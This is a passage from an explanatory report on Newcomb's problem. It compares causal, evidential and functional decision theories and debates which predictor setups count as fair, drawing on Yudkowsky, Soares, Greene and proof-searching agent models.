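| Take both | Take one | Neither |

Neal says the last two plans make the problem somewhat incoherent, because the forecast influences the choice. He credits Viger and colleagues with noticing the contrarian in the last row. She takes both boxes if the predictor fills the box and one if it leaves the box empty, so no predictor, however good, can be right about her. The predictor can't be wrong about someone who follows the plan in the third row, even if it has no information about her.

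The contrarian is still predictable, and the predictor may know exactly what she would do on seeing a full or an empty box. It could show her an empty box, write "she will take one" on a hidden slip of paper, and be right. But it can't also follow the rule that the contents of the box must match the forecast, because she does the opposite of whatever forecast the contents reveal. A predictor that must never be wrong therefore has to hide its forecast from her or refuse to let her play. Changing the rule would also work. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor forecasts only what she would do on seeing the million. It correctly forecasts that she would take both boxes, so it leaves the box empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing.

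Death faces the same difficulty. If he announces that he will be in Damascus, the traveller goes to Aleppo, so Death can keep predicting correctly only by staying silent. The fairy godmother can safely announce where the cake is. In a perfect prediction equilibrium, the players know the forecast and don't want to depart from it, because the method has removed every outcome that someone would depart from if it were forecast.

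Disclosure also creates a problem for EDT. If a person sees the million and is certain that the predictor is infallible, she gives probability 0 to taking both boxes. Calculating the expected value of taking both then means dividing zero by zero, because it depends on a probability conditional on something she is sure won't happen. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe this as a general problem for agents that know their own behaviour. They give the example of a program that can take $5 or $10 and first searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. It can end up proving that taking the $10 would earn nothing, and it then takes the $5 because of that proof. The proof is valid because the program doesn't take the $10, and a false supposition implies anything.

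Gallow's advice about the oracle suggests that the person can avoid the problem if she stops treating the forecast as certain while she decides. Once she gives taking both boxes a positive probability, EDT can compare the two options, and it recommends taking both, as it usually does when the boxes are transparent.

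## Which of these setups are fair

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Gibbard and Harper, early defenders of CDT, granted that both sides want the million and that one-boxers usually get it. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, they concluded that if someone "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded".

The philosopher James Joyce gave a fuller answer, using a version of the problem that Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, admires for making the causal facts so plain. On Monday a psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank and offers her a $1,000 bill. On Friday he put $1,000,000 in her account if he predicted that she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept. Irene is the kind of person he expects to refuse, and Rachel the kind he expects to accept:

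| | Refuses the $1,000 | Takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Irene | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Rachel | $0 | $1,000 |

Irene refuses the $1,000, Rachel accepts it, and Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel says she took the $1,000 because it was the most she could have got. Irene asks whether Rachel at least wishes she were more like Irene. Rachel does, but what she wishes for is Irene's row of the table, where she would still take the $1,000.

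People sometimes read Gibbard and Harper, and David Lewis, as saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene thinks this claim is false and doubts that they meant it. The predictor pays people it expects to take only one box, a choice causalists happen to consider irrational. Someone who paid for irrationality itself would be setting a very different problem. Greene thinks causalists should simply accept that rational people end up poorer here.

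Gibbard and Harper also argued that the question proves too much. They imagined a million people who open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of these, 10,000 find a million dollars, and 9,900 of those 10,000 then leave the $1,000 behind. EDT and CDT both recommend taking it. If riches showed who was rational, those 9,900 would be the rational ones, which Gibbard and Harper found absurd. This is a good reply to a follower of EDT, but Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion. He thinks Gibbard and Harper call the choice absurd only because they judge it by the theory they already hold, instead of asking which way of choosing makes people rich.

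### Two standards of fairness

We can't always tell who is rational by who gets rich, because anyone can invent a problem that rewards a silly way of choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. These people do badly in most situations, but very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly those who choose this way. A causalist can say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same way.

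An earlier version by Yudkowsky shows the problem with the alphabetical case. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence will kill a woman's daughter unless the woman chooses between the boxes by alphabetical order. If she takes box A to save her daughter, the superintelligence reads her thoughts, sees that she had another reason, and kills the child. Two mothers can therefore both take box A and get different outcomes because their reasons differ.

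Newcomb's predictor responds only to which option an agent will choose, whatever her reasons. Suppose the options are called "both boxes" and "one box", and an agent always picks the option that comes first alphabetically. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000, just as a follower of CDT does. If someone renames the second option "a single box", she takes that instead and gets $1 million.

Yudkowsky calls a problem *decision-determined* if everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff, whatever reasoning produced the decision. He then tightens this into a condition on the mechanism, the step-by-step account of how each person's payoff comes about. No step may refer to any property of the person except the sort of choice she makes in some decision she actually faces in the problem. Chance is allowed, so a predictor that fills the box for 90% of one-boxers can still qualify. Nozick's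 original problem fails this condition because it has a special rule for people who toss a coin.

The tighter condition is there because a record of past payoffs can mislead. Yudkowsky gives an example with two vaccines and two genotypes:

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | Sick for a week | Sick for a month |
| Second genotype | Sick for a week | Sick for a day |

Suppose everyone who has ever chosen vaccine B happened to have the first genotype. In the record, vaccine A was always followed by a week of illness and vaccine B by a month, so people who made the same choice had the same outcome. But someone who knows she has the second genotype would be foolish to rely on the record. The mechanism depends on genotype, so the problem is not decision-determined.

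A stricter standard of fairness suits causalists better. A problem is *action-determined* if the only facts about the person that its mechanism uses are actions she has already performed. Yudkowsky claims that no theory can do better than CDT on these problems, and he concedes that there is some justice in holding people to account only for what they have done. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, since the predictor responds to a choice the person has yet to make.

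Yudkowsky and Soares give a looser definition, which has become the usual reference point. In a *fair problem*, the person's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. This excludes a mind reader who pays people for following EDT or for what they would do in some other problem. They argue that it includes Newcomb's problem, because the predictor punishes people for two-boxing, not for being rational. A person can choose what she does even if she can't choose her decision procedure, and anyone who predictably takes one box gets the high payoff.

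A causalist may object that the purpose of decisions is to produce good effects through action, and that a predictor adds an irrelevant kind of effect. On this view, paying people for the choices they are going to make is like paying them to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a version of Parfit's driver in the desert, in which the rescue costs the driver $20 in fuel and food and a trustworthy traveller will pay $100 for it. A selfish driver has good reason to work out which travellers will pay, and needs no opinion about rationality to do so. The example shows that payment for predicted choices can arise naturally, but it doesn't show that paying the driver is rational once the traveller is home, which Parfit himself denied.

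### The six predictors compared

The two standards give the following verdicts on the predictors in this report's earlier cases, if the usual prizes are in the boxes:

| The opaque box is full if ... | Causalist's standard: only actions performed count | Yudkowsky's standard: only decisions count |
|---|---|---|
| the person belongs to a group that mostly takes one box | Unfair: her nationality fixed the contents | Unfair: a Dane and a Swede who choose alike find different boxes |
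| she carries a gene that inclines people to take one box | Unfair: her gene fixed the contents | Unfair: a carrier and a non-carrier who choose alike find different boxes |
| she holds an approved decision theory | Unfair: her theory fixed the contents | Unfair: two people can take one box for different reasons and find different boxes |
| a simulation of her reasoning takes one box | Unfair: the simulation ended before she acted | Fair, if the simulation is equally reliable for all ways of thinking |
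| a scanner finds that she intends to take one box | Unfair: the scan came before the act | Unfair if people change their minds: some two-boxers then get the million and others don't |
| a seer foresees her taking one box | Fair if the act causes the forecast, otherwise unfair | Fair |

The cases involving groups and genes are unfair by both standards, so we can judge them without settling which standard is right. In the chewing-gum problem, people without the gene live longer whatever they decide, so their better health doesn't show that they reason better. The same is true of the millions that the Danes receive.

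The theory detector is unfair if it leaves the box empty for people just because they follow CDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares agree. Its fairness is harder to judge if it also works out what CDT recommends, although the detection gap can be equally large either way. The two cases would differ for a follower of CDT who has bound herself in advance to take one box. A detector that responds only to her theory leaves her box empty, while one that predicts her decision should fill it.

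Whether Kavka's scanner is fair depends on what counts as a decision. Yudkowsky treats the decision and the act as the same thing and gives no weight to earlier resolutions. He recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a gas station, and held that this was permissible as long as he had intended to buy gas when he turned in. Yudkowsky assumes that his predictor can't be tricked this way, but Kavka's scanner can be. Someone could call forming the intention a separate decision, which would make the toxin puzzle fair, but Kavka denies that people can form intentions at will.

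Fairness in Yudkowsky's sense requires the forecast to follow the decision closely, by any means, so it doesn't depend on whether the predictor is endogenous or exogenous. For example, the problem is unfair with a detector that rewards a theory, which is an endogenous predictor, but fair with a seer, which is an exogenous one.

### A predictor that simulates one fixed theory

A footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares shows how hard the definition is to complete. They imagine keeping a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishing anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT may win. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet it seems unfair to Fiona. The sensible comparison would be with a CDT follower who faces a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no principled general method for turning one problem into the other.

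A milder rule causes more trouble. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the aim behind timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, which is that its followers should do better than followers of CDT wherever someone can predict them. Suppose the predictor simulates a follower of TDT facing this same problem. Whoever the actual player is, the predictor puts the million in the opaque box if the simulated person takes one box and leaves it empty if she takes both.

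A real follower of TDT reasons that the simulation will choose as she does. Taking one box gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,000, so she takes one. A follower of CDT can work this out, conclude that the box is full, and take both. The results are different if the predictor simulates a follower of CDT instead (and she doesn't suspect that she may be the simulation):

| Theory the predictor simulates | Opaque box | Follower of TDT gets | Follower of CDT gets |
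|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | Empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Followers of CDT get $1,000 more than followers of TDT in one case and the same amount in the other. But they get the million only because followers of TDT reliably leave the $1,000. When the predictor instead simulates an agent who follows the player's own theory, a follower of TDT gets $1,000,000 and a follower of CDT gets $1,000.

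In a version with ten boxes, followers of TDT lose much more. The predictor works out how likely a follower of TDT is to pick each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one. If several boxes tie, it uses the lowest-numbered one. The least likely of ten boxes has a probability of at most one tenth, so a follower of TDT does best by picking at random, which wins $100,000 on average. But then all ten boxes tie, and anyone else who understands the rule takes box 1 and gets the million. Followers of CDT would be at the same disadvantage if the predictor used their theory.

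As a follower of TDT sees it, the two-box version is unfair, even though it looks decision-determined. Everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets $1,001,000, whatever their reasons. But she could never have collected the $1,001,000, because if her theory had recommended both boxes, the simulation would have taken both and the predictor would have left out the $1,000,000. Taking both is therefore worth only $1,000 to her. Her theory has the same role as the genotype in the vaccine example. People who choose alike happen to get the same payoff, but they did not have the same options.

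A causalist will reject that reading and say that the follower of TDT faced a full box like everyone else, and would have left with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The dispute is about what would have happened if the follower of TDT had chosen differently, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about the same thing in Newcomb's problem. A definition of fairness that asks what a person *would* get from each decision can't settle the dispute neutrally, because the two sides have to resolve that disagreement before they can apply the definition.

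### A reasoner who can compute the forecast

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is cleverer than the person. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page collects posts about the reverse case, including one whose title is a question about whether the problem is fair. In this case, the person has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole calculation and learn the forecast. She then treats the forecast as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can't run her whole calculation, but it can infer that someone who knows the forecast will treat it as fixed, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. She gets $1,000, while someone who couldn't compute the forecast might have taken one box and received $1 million.

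A formal model makes this precise by replacing both parties with programs that search for proofs. It uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set for whole numbers, and of ZFC, the usual set for set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever PA proves about whole numbers is true. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and leaves it empty if it finds a proof that the agent takes both or finds neither proof. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, then to $1,000, then to nothing. It performs the act in the first proof it finds, and takes both boxes if it finds none.

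The result depends on who has which axioms and how long each may search:

| | Agent that takes one box | Agent that takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to a large fixed length | All PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a large fixed length |
| Which one can trace the other's whole run | The predictor | The agent |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

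(Searching all PA proofs is an endless task, so the model idealises and lets a program finish it.)

In the version in the middle column, the agent's search is limited. Its program must therefore stop, and a proof in PA can include the entire run. So if the agent takes one box, PA proves that it does. Conversely, ZFC can prove that PA's theorems are true, so if PA proves that the agent takes one box, the agent does. Together, these give a short ZFC proof that the agent takes one box exactly when the predictor finds a proof that it will, which is also when the box is full.

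The agent first looks for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000. It can't find one, because if it did, it would perform that act, and tracing the run would show a smaller payoff, so ZFC would contradict itself. It then looks for a proof that some act leads to $1,000,000. It finds the short proof that taking one box leads to that payoff, so it takes one box. The predictor traces the run, finds the proof and fills the box.

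In the right-hand column, the predictor's search is the limited one, so PA can trace the predictor's run and prove what is in the box. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000. The agent looks for a proof of this first, so it takes both. If the box is empty, PA cannot prove that any act leads to more than $1,000, because the agent would then act on the proof and get less, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent then finds a proof that taking both leads to $1,000, and again takes both. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find among its ZFC proofs, so the predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and it leaves the opaque one empty.

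The agent in the right-hand column is right about the box. By computing the forecast, it has in effect made the opaque box transparent, and it loses the million just as followers of EDT and CDT do when the box really is transparent. Its one excuse is that it has no guarantee that the predictor's proofs are right, because PA can't prove that ZFC is free of contradictions. The agent that takes one box, by contrast, can prove that its predictor is reliable.

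One can argue that the problem is unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent thinks. A predictor that can follow only short arguments fills the box for a one-boxer whose reasoning is simple but leaves it empty for one whose reasoning is too long, which breaks Yudkowsky's condition. This agent, however, lost because the predictor could follow its reasoning and correctly forecast that it would take both boxes. An agent that settled on one box before looking at the forecast, by an argument the predictor could follow, would have received the million.

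The case for calling the problem fair is stronger if the predictor and the agent meet many times. A predictor that learns from earlier rounds will come to know the agent's habits even if it can't follow the agent's program, and then only the habits matter. Bargaining can have the same structure. Suppose two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each gets that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, but nothing otherwise. A player who knows that her opponent can predict her perfectly may write 9, confident that the opponent will foresee this and write 1. The better predictor then gets less money, and calling the game unfair would not change that.

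### Whether success generalises

Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who varies the treatment, holds everything else fixed and looks at the results. The decision theorist can do this in a thought experiment, but must first choose what to vary. If she varies the act, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whether the opaque box is closed or open. If she varies the decision theory before the predictor makes its prediction, theories that recommend one box yield far more in both versions. Greene thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers really disagree about which experiment bears on rationality, and that the argument over how to define expected value is a distraction.

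This approach does little to support EDT, whose followers get rich when the boxes' contents are hidden but stay poor when they are visible. In a world of transparent boxes, followers of some third theory could ask EDT's followers why they aren't rich. Greene concludes that the winnings of EDT's followers in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise.

He is more sympathetic to theories designed for success, but finds that each of the three he examines has a gap:

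- Gauthier's early theory tells a person to act on whatever plan it was once best to adopt. A plan to take one box was best before the forecast and a plan to take both was best after it, and the theory doesn't say which moment counts.
- Edward McClennen ties the answer to the moment when the person actually made a resolution. This fails in the usual story, where she first hears of the predictor after it has finished.
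- Christopher Meacham has her follow the strategy she would have chosen for herself before she had any evidence at all. On a causal reading, that strategy is to take one box only if she thinks the forecast probably enough still lies ahead. The threshold is 0.001 with the usual prizes and a nearly perfect predictor. Greene doubts that anyone without evidence could have a definite probability for what time it is.

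He mentions FDT as a possible way out and leaves open whether it succeeds.

Greene also counts only problems in which people have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, and in which the conditions for payment do not essentially refer to the decision theory they use. Without that last restriction, he says, the comparison would be like judging a flu treatment worse than a placebo after someone had poisoned everyone who received the treatment. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing. Even so, Greene suspects that no theory does best on every problem that qualifies. The case of the agent that can compute its predictor's forecast seems to support this, since the agent has accurate beliefs and unlimited search, and the predictor responds only to what the agent will do.

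Greene points out that if an exogenous predictor made its forecast before a person was born, her theory can't have influenced it, so the experiment measures the effect of whatever produced her. The same reasoning applies to the passport reader and the blood test. Under the restriction, one-boxers' riches in these setups are therefore no evidence for their theory, even by a standard that judges theories by their success.

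### Sorting problems or weighing them

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the focus on fair problems with an argument from symmetry. In a problem the post calls Newcomb's Revenge, a person gets the million if she *would* take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. In Newcomb's Apology, she gets it if she would take one. Either way she can also pick up $1,000 now. If nothing warns the simulated person that she isn't facing the ordinary problem, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives these results:

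| | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Give the three problems weights n, r and a, according to how much each should count. Then:

FDT's advantage = n × $999,000 + (a − r) × $1,000,000

If Revenge and Apology get equal weight, they cancel out and FDT wins in the remaining setups. The post treats rewards for holding a particular theory the same way, since for every predictor that pays followers of CDT, one can imagine another that pays followers of FDT.

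The cancelling depends on giving a problem and its mirror image equal weight, and being able to describe a mirror image doesn't show that the two are equally common. If r exceeds a by more than 0.999n, CDT comes out ahead. Some of the awkward cases also don't cancel. In the two-box problem where the predictor simulates one fixed theory, followers of CDT were $1,000 ahead when it simulated TDT, but followers of TDT gained no advantage when it simulated CDT.

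A discussion under the post raises a difficulty for the phrase "the problem at hand". Suppose a person may be facing a small Newcomb problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000, or may be a simulation whose answer to that problem decides whether someone gets a billion dollars for two-boxing. If she thinks the two equally likely, FDT recommends that she take both boxes, although it recommends one box in the small problem alone. Its answer to a fair problem thus depends on which other problems she might be in. Another commenter rejects the definition altogether, arguing that what is useful in a situation depends on causes, so a predictor that punishes people for taking the most useful option does single out followers of CDT.

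Some researchers doubt that it is worth defining a class of fair problems. On their view, a theory should do well on the problems that people or programs will actually meet, and failing on a problem that never arises doesn't matter. Calling a problem unfair may just be a way to excuse a theory for failing on it. They can point out that each proposed class of fair problems suits a particular theory. CDT does best on action-determined problems. For decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky constructs an agent named Gloria, who works out the payoff of each type of decision and makes the one with the highest payoff. She does best on these problems by construction, and he is careful not to infer from this that she is rational.

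Still, every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, so Gloria does as well as a follower of CDT on the problems that suit CDT, and better on many others. If the class were widened again to let payoffs depend on the theory itself, no theory would be best on every problem, which is a good reason to draw the line where Yudkowsky does. But few real situations fall clearly on one side of that line. He admits that even the traveller in the desert, his best everyday example, is not strictly decision-determined. Some people blush more readily than others, and some sincerely but wrongly believe that they will pay, so two travellers who would make the same decision may not both get a ride.
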